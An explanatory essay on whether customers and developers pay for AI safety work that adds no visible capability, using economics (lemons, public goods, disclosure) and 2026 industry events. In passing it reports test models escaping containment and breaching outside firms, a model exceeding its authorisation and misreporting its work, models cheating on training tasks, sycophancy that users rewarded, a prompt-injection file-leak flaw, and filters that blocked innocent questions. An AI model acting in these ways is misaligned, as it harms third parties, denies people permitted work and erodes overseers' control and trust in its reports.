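# Whether Users and AI Developers Pay for Safety Work That Adds No Visible Capability

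## What safety work without visible capability is, and who could pay for it

Safety-only work is any release, patch or piece of research that lowers the risk of harm from an AI system without adding a feature or ability that a user would notice. It is done by companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train general AI models and sell access to them, and by universities, nonprofits and government institutes. It takes researchers' time and a lot of computing power. A new capability can earn back such costs because customers notice it and will pay for it or leave a rival to get it. Safety-only work has no such obvious source of income. Economists have long asked who, if anyone, will pay for pollution control, basic science and national defence, and the same question applies here.

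### A release, a patch and a shared tool

Most product announcements describe changes customers can see. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI advertised better slides and spreadsheets, cleaner code, and a 20% price cut for businesses using its top model. Six months earlier, it had made a different kind of change to ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), a specialised model now writes short notes when a conversation contains signs that someone may be at risk, and ChatGPT can use those notes if a later conversation turns dangerous. This matters because a request that looks innocent alone may look dangerous given what the user wrote earlier. In simulated high-risk cases spanning several conversations, safe responses from the default model improved by 39% for suicide or self-harm and by 52% for harm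 to others.

OpenAI also tested whether the notes made answers in ordinary chats worse, and found that users had no meaningful preference between answers with the notes and answers without them. This makes the update a clear example of a safety-only release. Most subscribers will never have a conversation in which the notes matter, and they cannot tell that anything changed in the conversations they do have.

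A patch fixes a flaw in a product that people already use. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, a program that reads and edits files on a programmer's own computer. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes how an attacker who got their own text in front of the agent could have made it leak files and other data. The entry rates the flaw as medium severity, 6.5 out of 10. Version 2.1.163 fixed it. Customers whose copy updates itself already had the fix when the notice appeared, so many of them were protected before they could have known about the problem. Patches to AI products sometimes change the model as well as the code. When a new class of attacks threatened the agent in its Atlas browser, OpenAI shipped an update that included a newly trained model.

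Shared research also helps developers that didn't do it. In October 2025 Anthropic launched Petri, a free set of tests that works on any large language model, including competitors' models. One AI model acts out invented situations with the model under test, and another scores the transcripts for deception, flattery and willingness to help with harmful requests. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, uses Petri as a major part of its testing for whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic has since handed the tool to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that others in the industry will regard the results as neutral. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model from Sonnet 4.5 onward, but it receives only part of the tool's benefit. Companies also use safety research from universities. Before Meta released its model Muse Spark, its scientists tested it with PropensityBench,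 a framework from a project led by the University of Maryland, according to UMIACS's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New Multimodal AI Model* (2026), a notice from the university's computing institute.

The boundary of this category is unclear. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that some safety measures also advance capabilities, and others need advanced capabilities to work at all. Some have drawbacks that users can see. In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had fallen short on staying within its authorisation and on how it reported its work to the user. Jain also described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness" when a task gets difficult (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over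 safety concerns*). A customer would notice a lazy agent, and would probably notice one that misreported what it had done, so training against those faults belongs only partly in this category.

### Who gains

OpenAI paid up front for its ChatGPT update, and Anthropic did the same for its patch and for Petri. Whether a developer gets such money back depends on who benefits and whether they have a way to pay.

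Users are the people who use the product directly, such as someone in a crisis who benefits from the ChatGPT update or a programmer who benefits from the Claude Code patch. They can pay through a subscription or reward a safer product by choosing it over another, though many use free versions.

A deploying firm builds a provider's model into its own product or operations, such as a bank that offers account holders a chatbot. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) separates these firms from the model provider that supplies them. The distinction is useful because the bank's customers will blame the bank if the chatbot misbehaves. Unlike an individual, the bank also usually pays by the token, a fragment of a word. OpenAI charges $8 for every million tokens that GPT-6.2 Astra reads and $40 for every million it writes, with no separate charge for whatever safeguards come with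 the model.

Developers benefit from tests, methods and findings that others publish. They could help pay for this work, but once it is public they don't need to.

Safety work can protect third parties, who have not bought the model. CBS News reported that in the summer of 2026, two models OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and breached another company, Hugging Face. Better containment would have protected Hugging Face, which had no part in the sale of either model. Third parties' money reaches safety work only when somebody acts for them, such as a government that spends taxes, a donor, or a court that awards damages.

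| | User | Deploying firm | Other developers | Third parties | Can the buyer see the gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-only release (ChatGPT update) | Gains in a crisis | Gains if its product uses the safer model | Gain little, unless they can copy the method | Gain when the danger is to others | Hardly ever |
| Patch (Claude Code fix) | Gains: files stay private | Gains: company data stay private | Gain only if they have a similar flaw | Gain if the files hold their data | Sees the notice, but no attack that it prevented |
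| Shared research (Petri) | Gains later, through safer models | Gains later, through safer models | Gain directly | Gain later, through safer models | No |

One piece of safety work often benefits several groups. The ChatGPT update covers suicide, where the user is at risk, and violence, where the person at risk may never have used ChatGPT. Even a subscriber who fully understood the update and paid exactly what it was worth to them would pay for only part of its value.

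### The economic terms

Willingness to pay is the most a buyer would give up for a product or for one of its attributes. Someone who would pay up to $20 a month for a chatbot, and up to $23 for the same chatbot with better safeguards, is willing to pay $3 a month for the safeguards. That figure measures what the safeguards are worth to the buyer, given what the buyer understands about them. It includes other people's safety only as much as the buyer cares about it.

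The figure omits an externality, which is a cost or benefit that falls on people who are neither buyer nor seller and so does not enter the price. The damage to Hugging Face was an externality because OpenAI's customers did not bear it when they paid for ChatGPT. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes a broader version of this point about AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. It argues that firms that deploy agents without verifying them keep the gains, while society bears the risk of a large failure.

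A spillover is the part of the benefit of one developer's research that goes to other developers. If a competitor finds a fault in its own model by running Petri, that discovery is a spillover from Anthropic's work. Spillovers are common in all research, and they do not always stop a company from investing. According to the chapter *Public Goods* in an open economics textbook, perhaps a third or a half of the social benefit of new inventions goes to people other than the inventor, which leaves the rest for the inventor. Safety research also has fixed costs that come at the start, a difficulty that *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) pairs with spillovers. The developer has to spend the money before it knows what the research will find, and the amount is the same however many companies use the findings.

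A public good is something that one party can use without leaving less for others, and that non-payers can't be kept from using. In his encyclopedia article *Public Goods*, the economist Tyler Cowen gives the example of a fireworks show, which the neighbours can watch from their windows without paying. Free-riding means benefiting from something others pay for while paying nothing, or less than one's share. Cowen argues that even if the show is worth ten dollars to each neighbour, few will pay that much, because each hopes the rest will pay. The show may then never take place, even though the neighbours together value it at more than it costs.

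People who call AI safety a public good may mean either of two things. One is knowledge, such as a method for catching deception in a model. Any number of developers can use the method at once, but its discoverer can keep it secret. Blomquist and colleagues call something that many can share but its owner can withhold a club good, and unpublished safety research fits that description. It becomes a public good if the developer chooses to publish it. The other is a low risk of disaster, which resembles Blomquist and colleagues' examples of a stable climate and the eradication of a disease. A developer cannot lower that risk for its own subscribers alone. Blomquist and colleagues conclude that markets may provide too little safety, because a company pays the whole cost of its precautions but cannot capture all of the benefit.

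A credence good is a product whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. Diners can judge a meal once they have eaten it, but a person who has never been in crisis could chat with ChatGPT for years without learning how well it responds to someone who is. If buyers cannot tell good products from bad, the good ones may disappear from the market, which economists call the lemons problem.

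### Why the incentive to invest is weak

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that drew on more than 100 experts, describes the problem most broadly. It says private companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. A diffuse harm does so little to each victim that few will complain or sue. When a harm is delayed, the developer earns revenue long before anyone is injured. And if nobody can trace a harm to a particular model, customers have no reason to abandon that model and courts have no one to hold responsible. The report's example is AI systems that people use to make intimate images of someone without consent. The victims suffer psychological and social harm that isn't included in the cost of developing the product.

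Competition adds to the pressure, because a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. Bengio and colleagues see a similar trade-off between countries that regard AI as a strategic asset. The law could in principle make whoever causes an injury pay for it, and victims can already sue under existing rules. But much of the information about how developers manage risk is not public, and responsibility is divided among the developer, the builder of the application, the firm that deploys it and the user. Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain whether current liability rules are adequate.

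Developers may still have reasons to spend on safety. Bengio and colleagues write only that market dynamics "may" cause company incentives to differ from what would be best for society. They also note that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, though there is limited evidence so far on how well those measures work over time. Their argument establishes the direction of the market pressure but not how strong it is.

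They also list unequal information separately from market failure. Developers know which safety faults turned up during training and how their models did on internal tests, and outsiders often do not. Buyers may therefore fail to pay for safety that would benefit them because they cannot recognise it. A trustworthy test could help those buyers. It would help Hugging Face much less, since a ChatGPT subscriber who knew everything about OpenAI's containment would still be paying mainly to protect somebody else. Any piece of safety work, and any proposal to fund it, therefore raises the questions of whether the person who pays receives the benefit and whether that person can see it.

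## Which safety work customers pay for

A self-interested buyer will pay for safety only up to the harm it expects to bear. Suppose better safeguards in a chatbot would save a bank $50,000 a year in fraud losses and complaints, and save people who have no account there another $200,000. The bank would add at most $50,000 a year to what it pays the model provider, unless it expects those people to sue. It might add less, because buyers often cannot check whether safeguards work.

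The provider may not collect even that much. *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (Spence, 1975) examines a monopolist that chooses both the price and the quality of its product. The price reflects what an improvement is worth to the marginal buyer, who is undecided about purchasing, but not what it is worth to people who would have bought the product anyway.

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 potential subscribers and charges everyone the same price. Four hundred are devoted users who depend on it and would pay up to $30 a month, while the other 600 are occasional users who would pay up to $20. The provider does best by charging $20, which brings in $20,000 a month. At $30, it would keep only the devoted users and take in $12,000. A safeguard that each devoted user values at $3 a month, and occasional users don't value at all, would be worth $1,200 a month to users. But it would earn the provider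 nothing, because raising the price above $20 would lose the occasional users.

If the occasional users are instead the ones who value the safeguard at $3, the provider can charge everyone $23 and collect an extra $3,000 a month for a safeguard worth only $1,800 to its users. It might then spend more on the safeguard than it is worth to them.

Let P(x, q) be the price at which the provider can sell x subscriptions of quality q. A small improvement in quality raises revenue by x · ∂P/∂q, the number of buyers multiplied by what the marginal buyer would pay for the improvement. Its value to the buyers is the sum of what each of them would pay. Leaving aside effects on people outside the sale, the provider therefore supplies too little quality for a given number of buyers when the marginal buyer would pay less for the improvement than the average buyer would, and too much when the marginal buyer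 would pay more.

AI providers compete with one another, but each sets its own prices and has reason to watch the customers who are closest to leaving. If those customers are hospitals whose lawyers won't approve the contract, the provider gains by fixing whatever worries the lawyers, whereas if they are programmers tired of refusals, it gains by having its model refuse fewer requests.

### Safety that doubles as product quality

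Some safety work also improves the product for paying customers. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which announces a model released on 1 September 2026, tells customers that the model avoids shortcuts that lead to poorer work. Among the safety results, it also reports that the model cheated on its training tasks less often than its predecessor did. A programmer who wants working code and a safety researcher who worries about deceptive agents would both welcome that change.

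Customers also pay for protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the model reads. A firm that deploys an agent doesn't want it to leak confidential files, as Claude Code could have done before its patch.

Honest customers gain very little by paying for other safeguards. A filter that stops a model from helping to make a biological weapon is a public good, so customers benefit whether or not they pay for it. They are likely to notice the filter only when it blocks an innocent question. Research into keeping much more capable future models under control is even harder to sell, because many of the people it would protect are not customers today and some have not been born.

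| Safety work | What the paying customer gets | Who else gains | Likely to sell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability and following instructions | Work done as requested, with less checking | People whom the agent's mistakes would hurt | Yes |
| Data security | Confidential files stay private | People named in the files | Yes, especially to regulated firms |
| Fewer wrongful refusals | Fewer interruptions | Hardly anyone | Yes |
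| Refusing to help with weapons or cyberattacks | Some protection from blame, and interruptions when the filter errs | Potential victims | Rarely |
| Research on controlling future models | Very little now | People in the future | No |

Anthropic's leaders have argued that safety pays because businesses care so much about the first two rows. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), chief executive Dario Amodei told *Fortune* that the company's commercial success follows from its aim of building safe AI. He said businesses want models they can easily control and understand, and that avoiding disaster also requires such models. On a sales page, Anthropic makes a narrower pitch, promising that its business product meets the rules on data retention, access and audits that "typically block adoption".

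This argument is good for the parts of safety that both customers and everyone else want, but much weaker for the rest. A bank wants a model that obeys it, but the public also needs the model to refuse when someone at the bank, or a thief using the bank's password, asks for help attacking another company. Controllable models may be necessary to avoid disaster, as Amodei said, but not sufficient.

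Anthropic met this problem when it tried to monitor business customers for misuse. An attacker can split a job across many sessions and accounts, so a provider may need to keep conversations for some time to spot the pattern. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would keep conversations with Claude Fable 5, then its most capable model on general release, for 30 days. The monitoring could help customers by catching someone using their stolen credentials, but much of the benefit would go to an attacker's other targets, and customers had to let another company hold their confidential data. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Plans to Tweak Data Retention Rules After Enterprise Concerns* recounts a 10 June report that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the change.

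On 19 August OpenAI previewed a system closer to what these customers wanted. It would look for misuse across related conversations without retaining customers' data, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic soon responded with its own system, which it says in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* it worked on with more than 100 customers. The data stays in cloud storage that each customer controls. Anthropic's software scans it for signs of serious misuse and sends any warnings to the customer's own staff, with no need for review by Anthropic employees.

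In this case, customer pressure changed the monitoring to a version that banks and other regulated firms could accept. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, so any return has to come from customers who would otherwise have used a different model or none at all.

The change still had drawbacks for third parties. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with no data retention, even though Anthropic had said that effective detection required keeping data. The new design also relies on customers to act on the warnings, and a bank has less reason to stop its own profitable project from harming others than to stop a thief who is using its account.

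### What people bid in experiments

Experiments can measure the value of a safeguard separately from the rest of a product. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tested how much people would pay for a label guaranteeing that an AI system would not leak their data. They let 610 online workers choose between a standard basket of products, worth 20 coins, and one personalised by AI, worth 35. Fifty coins were worth a dollar.

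Participants who chose the personalised basket had to share personal data, which might leak to a seller's pricing algorithm. A leak raised the price of a later purchase by 30 coins. Some participants knew the chance of a leak was 30%, while others knew only that it was between 10% and 50%. A comparison group also shared data, but it never leaked, and a lottery decided whether they paid the extra 30 coins.

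Everyone then bid between 0 and 30 coins for protection in a second round. A computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the protection at that price. This gives people a reason to bid honestly. A higher bid makes a purchase more likely but doesn't change the price, so someone who exaggerates may pay more than they wanted to.

The protection couldn't be worth more than 15 coins in money, because a participant could always take the standard basket instead and lose only 15 coins. People who had turned down the personalised basket should therefore have bid 15, and people who had accepted it should have bid less, since they had already taken the risk for 15 extra coins. But those who had accepted bid 17.7 coins on average, and those who had declined bid 13.6. Even participants who had accepted knowing that the chance of a leak was 30%, and so faced an average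 loss of 9 coins, bid 17.3.

The sums are small, since 17.7 coins is about 35 cents, roughly 5 cents more than the most the label could be worth. The bidding scale is another reason for caution, because its midpoint, 15 coins, was also the optimal bid for many participants. Someone who chose a number near the middle without doing the arithmetic would therefore have appeared to bid carefully.

The comparison group bid about as much to avoid the lottery as the others bid to avoid a leak, which suggests that many participants mainly wanted to avoid an uncertain bill rather than to protect their privacy. Privacy seemed to matter more after a leak. When Erlei and colleagues revealed the outcome and let people change their bids, participants whose data had leaked raised theirs by about 3 or 4 coins on average, while those who had lost the lottery hardly changed theirs.

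Erlei and colleagues give three reasons why these bids may be higher than an ordinary privacy label would attract. Their label removed the risk completely, and participants could trust it. The loss would come almost immediately, whereas the harm from a real leak may come years later. The loss was also a simple number of coins, while a real leak can do many kinds of damage that are hard to add up. The researchers also cite earlier field experiments in which many shoppers wouldn't pay even a modest premium for more privacy.

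The result is still encouraging for safety work that protects the buyer. People will pay for a guarantee against a loss of their own when they understand the loss and trust the guarantee. But participants bore the whole loss from a leak themselves, so their bids don't show what they would have paid to protect someone else.

Another experiment, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), collected bids for entire AI models from 530 people from 52 countries who had taken part in an earlier study of what users want from AI. Each participant talked to four models without knowing which was which, then gave the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each, from nothing to $10. One was an ordinary Llama model, two were versions of it with extra training on people's preferences, and the fourth used written information about the participant to tailor its answers.

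The bidding followed the same random-price procedure, but no one had to buy a subscription, so participants had no financial reason to bid accurately. They bid $0.43 more a week for the model trained on their own preferences than for the ordinary one, and $0.33 more for the model trained on everyone's preferences combined.

These bids show a possible conflict between safety and what users like, though they don't put a price on any safety feature. The two specially trained models scored half a point higher on a ten-point scale of sycophancy, meaning that they flattered people more and disagreed with them less. After Kirk and colleagues accounted for the length of the answers and several other traits, each additional point of sycophancy was associated with a rise of 2.25 points in participants' ratings of the models, on a scale from 0 to 100.

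Sycophancy probably explains only a small part of the models' appeal. An extra half point of sycophancy corresponds to a little over one extra point in the ratings, while the specially trained models beat the ordinary one by four to six points. Greater specificity and greater length both mattered more than sycophancy. Still, a developer that trained a model to flatter less would remove something these users rewarded. Kirk and colleagues warn that the traits people like in a short test may be bad for them over months or years.

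### A precedent from cars

Airbags are a useful comparison because buyers could tell whether a car had them, although few ever saw one work. General Motors built about 10,000 cars with airbags for the 1974 to 1976 model years and then stopped, saying too few people wanted them. Its officials later acknowledged that the company had done too little to promote airbags.

In *Automobile Air Bags in the 1990s*, Mannering and Winston (1995) found that carmakers offered airbags because customers were willing to pay for them. Customers became more willing to pay as they heard from friends and the media about crashes in which airbags had inflated. Mannering and Winston concluded that the market had generally worked efficiently, and they questioned the value of safety regulation.

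Regulation also helped airbags spread. According to the Mercatus Center (1998), a research centre at George Mason University, a 1984 federal rule required cars to have restraints that worked without any action by the passenger. Congress made airbags themselves compulsory in 1991. Customers' preferences may have helped airbags win out over other devices that satisfied the 1984 rule, but the rule already required carmakers to install one of them.

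Paying for a safety device also doesn't guarantee people end up safer. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data*, studied individual drivers who had airbags and antilock brakes. Safety-conscious drivers were more likely to get these devices, but the devices had no significant effect on collisions or injuries. Winston and colleagues suggest drivers used the added protection to make faster trips. A company that trusts its AI agent's safeguards might similarly stop checking the agent's work.

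Airbags mostly protect the people in the car, so they support Amodei's argument for safety features that serve the customer. They also show that demand for such features can grow as people learn from experience. But they give little reason to expect customers to pay for pedestrians' safety. If the drivers in the 2006 study did go faster, pedestrians may even have been worse off.

### The safeguard changes of 2026

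Anthropic's filters for Fable 5 are an example of a safeguard that protects third parties but annoys customers. Fable 5 had the same underlying capabilities as Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had decided in April 2026 not to release to the public because it was so good at hacking. When Fable 5 was released in June, smaller AI systems called classifiers checked its conversations for dangerous subjects. If a classifier flagged a conversation, a less capable model answered instead.

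The filters were so broad that a journalist who asked what protein was got the weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Anthropic had also planned to secretly make the model's answers worse when someone seemed to be developing a competing kind of advanced AI. Researchers objected so strongly that the company dropped the secrecy the next day and said it would openly switch those users to a weaker model.

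Anthropic had expected some of the frustration. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology questions at launch. Waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months, and a looser filter might have helped somebody make a biological weapon. The strict filter reduced that risk and let Anthropic start selling the model without the delay to customers who didn't need it for biology.

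On 7 August Anthropic announced a new biology filter that switched people to the weaker model about 85% less often. It also changed the cybersecurity filter with Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session on average.

Some customers had been close to leaving. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests to different AI models, said his users wanted to depend less on Claude partly because of the interventions (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). These customers are the marginal buyers in Spence's argument. The filters also lowered the scores that customers use to compare models. On AutomationBench, a test of business tasks, Fable 5 received a zero whenever its safeguards intervened.

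It is hard to say how much the complaints influenced the decision, because Anthropic had already told Axios in June that it was starting conservatively and would improve the filters over time. It also cut the cost of typical workloads by about 25% the day it released Fable 5.1, so even if customers stayed or returned afterwards, their behaviour would not show how much they valued fewer interruptions.

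On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the company's highest category of cybersecurity risk, and that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen the safeguards. In tests where people tried to trick the model into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warned that the extra checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

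Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* contrasted Anthropic's commercially friendly tone with OpenAI's more sober one, at a time when both companies hoped to go public. The difference was partly due to timing, since OpenAI was about to launch a model and Anthropic had launched its own almost three months earlier. OpenAI said that its safeguards would initially cause more friction than it ultimately wanted and that it would keep adjusting them. Both companies seem to have launched with strict filters and loosened them later.

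Anthropic's changes may have made its filters more accurate or less protective. Suppose a filter screens 100,000 biology questions, including 100 from people who want to cause harm, and at first blocks 10,000 innocent questions and 95 dangerous ones. Engineers could cut the wrongful blocks by 85%, to 1,500, by training the filter to distinguish the two kinds more accurately, and it might still block all 95 dangerous questions. They could also reach 1,500 by making the filter less sensitive, but it might then block only 70 dangerous questions.

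There is good evidence that Anthropic made the filter better targeted. It rewrote the biology classifier's rules with advice from internal and outside experts, then retrained the classifier. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model. For cybersecurity, Anthropic continued to restrict requests to write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. It commissioned tests from two outside organisations, along with automated testing by the security company Gray Swan, and reported no evidence of a way around the filters that it would rate critically severe.

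There are also reasons to think some protection was lost. The original biology filter blocked many questions that were almost certainly innocent in case a few were not, and the new one has a narrower safety margin. Anthropic warns that skilled attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. It says the new filter still "generally" catches harmful and risky requests, but gives no figure for how many it misses.

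The cybersecurity change was partly a change in the rules. Anthropic now lets people use Fable 5.1 to find flaws in software, which it regards as defensive work. Companies can use it to find and fix flaws in their own programs, but attackers also have to find a flaw before they can exploit it. Anthropic describes the improvement in one place as 60% fewer false positives and in another as about 60% fewer interventions. These measures differ because, if the old rules were meant to block searches for flaws, blocking one was an intervention but not a false positive.

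Anthropic also sells different levels of protection to different customers. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions, and Anthropic offers it only to organisations it has vetted, such as security teams and biology laboratories. This partly avoids the problem of setting one level for everybody, because a vaccine researcher can get useful answers without Anthropic giving the same answers to the public. It protects strangers only if the vetting works, and the customers who want access have no reason to ask for stricter vetting.

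Most customers would see the same improvement, fewer interruptions to their work, whether Anthropic had made its filters more accurate or just less sensitive. The people harmed by a missed attack may not be customers, in which case they couldn't respond by cancelling an account.

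## Why buyers cannot reward safety they cannot observe

A customer who can't tell an accurate filter from a lax one has no reason to pay extra for the accurate one. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof showed how badly this can damage a market, even when buyers would gladly pay for quality. His example was used cars. The owner knows whether a car is a lemon (one that keeps breaking down), but the buyer doesn't, so buyers offer what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, and the cars left on sale are worse than before.

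### Akerlof's argument in numbers

Suppose buyers value a safe AI model at $40 a month and an unsafe one at $22. The safe model costs its developer $30 a month per customer to supply, and the unsafe one costs $20. If buyers could tell them apart, both could sell at a profit, but the safe model would create more value because it is worth $10 a month more than it costs, compared with $2 for the unsafe one.

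Now suppose buyers can't tell them apart and know only that a share s of the models on sale are safe. The most they will pay for a model is its average value:

40s + 22(1 − s) = 22 + 18s

If 60% of models are safe, buyers will pay up to $32.80, which covers the cost of either kind. If only 40% are safe, they will pay at most $29.20, and a safe developer loses at least 80 cents on every subscription. A safe developer can break even only if the share of safe models, s, is at least four ninths, or about 44%, the point where 22 + 18s equals 30. Below that share, the safe models leave the market. Buyers then realise that only unsafe models remain and won't pay more than $22. Customers who would have paid $40 for a safe model can't buy one, even though nobody has lied and everybody has made a sensible decision.

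With more than two grades, the market can shrink in steps. Suppose a quarter of models are worth $40 and cost $30, a quarter are worth $31 and cost $26, and half are worth $22 and cost $20. Buyers will pay the average value of $28.75, which is less than the best models cost, so sellers withdraw those models. The average value of the rest is $25, so sellers withdraw the middle grade too.

The problem is worse for AI than for Akerlof's cars, because AI developers choose how much to spend on safety, while the cars were already good or bad before they reached the market. Even when 60% of models are safe, any one developer could save $10 per customer by switching to an unsafe model, and buyers would keep paying nearly the same price because they couldn't see the change. If enough developers did this, the share of safe models would fall below four ninths.

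AI companies differ from owners selling used cars because they sell under their own names for years and customers choose them largely for what their models can do. A developer with a very capable model can therefore afford some safety work that nobody notices. It is more likely to trim that work than to leave the market.

### Why experience teaches buyers so little

A brand can protect quality if customers find out when a company's product falls short. Customers often don't find out when an AI product falls short on safety, so AI safety is close to a credence good, meaning one whose quality buyers can't judge even after using it.

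Serious failures are rare. Suppose one model gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 conversations and a safer rival does so once in a million. Someone who has 1,000 conversations a year has about a 1% chance of getting such an answer from the more dangerous model, so nearly all of its users will think it is fine. To be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in 100,000 conversations, a user would need about 300,000 conversations without a failure, or 300 years of use. A bank whose chatbot has ten million conversations a year could tell the two models apart if its staff recognised dangerous answers, since it would expect about 100 from one model and 10 from the other.

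Safety failures are also hard to recognise. If a bank customer's file turns up on the internet, the cause may be the model, the bank's software or a careless employee. Failures can also come to light late. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were loose on the internet for several days before OpenAI realised. Anthropic then checked its records and found that its models had also broken into outside organisations, in cases going back to April. Customers can hardly be expected to consider a break-in when choosing a subscription if the developer itself can miss it for months.

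Askell, Brundage and Hadfield gave an early and thorough account of this problem for AI in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI. They start from the standard view in law and economics that market forces give companies a reason to make products safe, because customers avoid dangerous products or pay less for them, and companies that sell them damage their reputations. But this works only if companies know how safe their products are and customers can find out, either before they buy or by seeing what goes wrong afterwards.

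Askell and colleagues doubt that customers can judge the safety of a complex AI model any more than they can judge the safety of the software in an aircraft. Without that knowledge, customers can't pay less for riskier models or put pressure on companies that spend too little on safety. Waiting to see which models cause accidents leaves customers and the public exposed to harm, and some accidents may be impossible to undo.

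AI developers may not know how safe their models are either, because neural networks are hard to interpret and nobody can test every possible input. Akerlof's used-car seller knows when a car is a lemon, but an overconfident AI developer can sell an unsafe model in good faith. Requiring the developer to disclose everything it knows won't help until someone does the research to find out more.

### A market for lemons in the laboratory

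*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how people choose when some of the AI systems on offer are bad. Each of 330 online participants made 30 decisions: ten on whether a skin image showed signs of cancer, ten on whether to approve a loan, and ten on whether a hotel review was fake. Each correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about ten cents.

For each decision, participants could make it themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Based on earlier studies, the researchers expected people working alone to be right about 55% of the time. Each round had ten new systems, so participants couldn't find a good one and keep using it.

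Six groups of 50 people each faced ten systems, of which three, six or nine were bad, depending on the group. Some groups saw only the systems' names, while others also saw each system's accuracy in tests. All the good systems had high scores, but so did a third of the bad ones, which had poor training data and did badly on new cases. A seventh group, of 30 people, faced nine bad systems but saw both the accuracy and the quality of the training data, which was enough to identify the one good system with certainty.

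People who saw only names adjusted to the number of bad systems, but not nearly enough. They used AI too little when three systems were bad and too much when nine were. They learned after every decision whether the answer was right, yet their estimates of how many systems were bad hardly improved. Customers trying to judge a chatbot's safety get much less feedback.

Seeing the accuracy scores didn't make people hand over more decisions or fewer. It helped them choose a better system when they did.

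| Bad systems out of ten | High-scoring systems that were bad | Extra coins earned per ten decisions by people who saw the scores |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 of 8 | 36.4 |
| 6 | 2 of 6 | 23.8 |
| 9 | 3 of 4 | 8.0 (not statistically significant) |

An extra 36 coins is a little more than one additional right answer in ten. With six bad systems, picking at random would give the right answer 45% of the time, which is worse than deciding alone. Picking at random among the high scorers would raise that to 65%. The scores almost entirely made up for the increase from three bad systems to six. With nine bad systems, most of the high scorers were bad too, and the scores helped little.

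Even the fully informed group, who could see which system was right 90% of the time, gave it only about 58% of their decisions. That cost them 147 coins each on average, roughly a fifth of what they would have earned by always using it. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted the AI. The group was small, but its behaviour suggests that publishing the facts may not be enough for a developer to win customers.

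The experiment measured accuracy and data quality, not alignment, which is whether an AI system acts in line with what people intend and value. Prices were also fixed, so good systems couldn't leave the market as they do in Akerlof's argument. A bad system cost the participant money immediately, and people might give less attention to a safety score if the harm would come years later or fall on somebody else.

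### Why good developers don't simply prove it

A developer with a safe model can try to solve the problem Akerlof described by publishing evidence of the model's safety. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that, in ideal conditions, nearly every seller would disclose evidence of quality voluntarily.

If developers could prove for free which of the three grades their model belongs to ($40, $31 or $22), those with $40 models would do so, because otherwise they would get only the average price. Buyers would then know that a model without proof is worth at most $31, and $25 on average, so developers with $31 models would publish their proof too. Only developers with $22 models would stay silent, and buyers would infer that any model without proof is worth $22. Economists call this unravelling.

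Buyers can't safely treat an AI developer's silence about safety as an admission, because there are usually other explanations. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3.2 model in December 2025, the accompanying documents didn't mention any pre-release safety tests. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* noted that the company might have run tests and decided not to share them. The French developer Mistral didn't answer a safety survey from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, and came last in the resulting ranking. Mistral told the news agency AFP that the ranking's framework didn't suit its way of developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. That explanation isn't absurd, since Mistral lets people download and modify its models. A careless developer can therefore stay silent without buyers knowing that it is careless.

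Developers can also publish only favorable results. Erlei and colleagues cite research on food, where makers of healthy products put nutrition labels on them voluntarily and makers of unhealthy ones often didn't. Compulsory labels then changed what people bought. An AI company can choose the tests on which its model does well, or bury a bad result in a long technical document. It may have a good reason to withhold some details, since a full description of a safeguard's weak points would help attackers.

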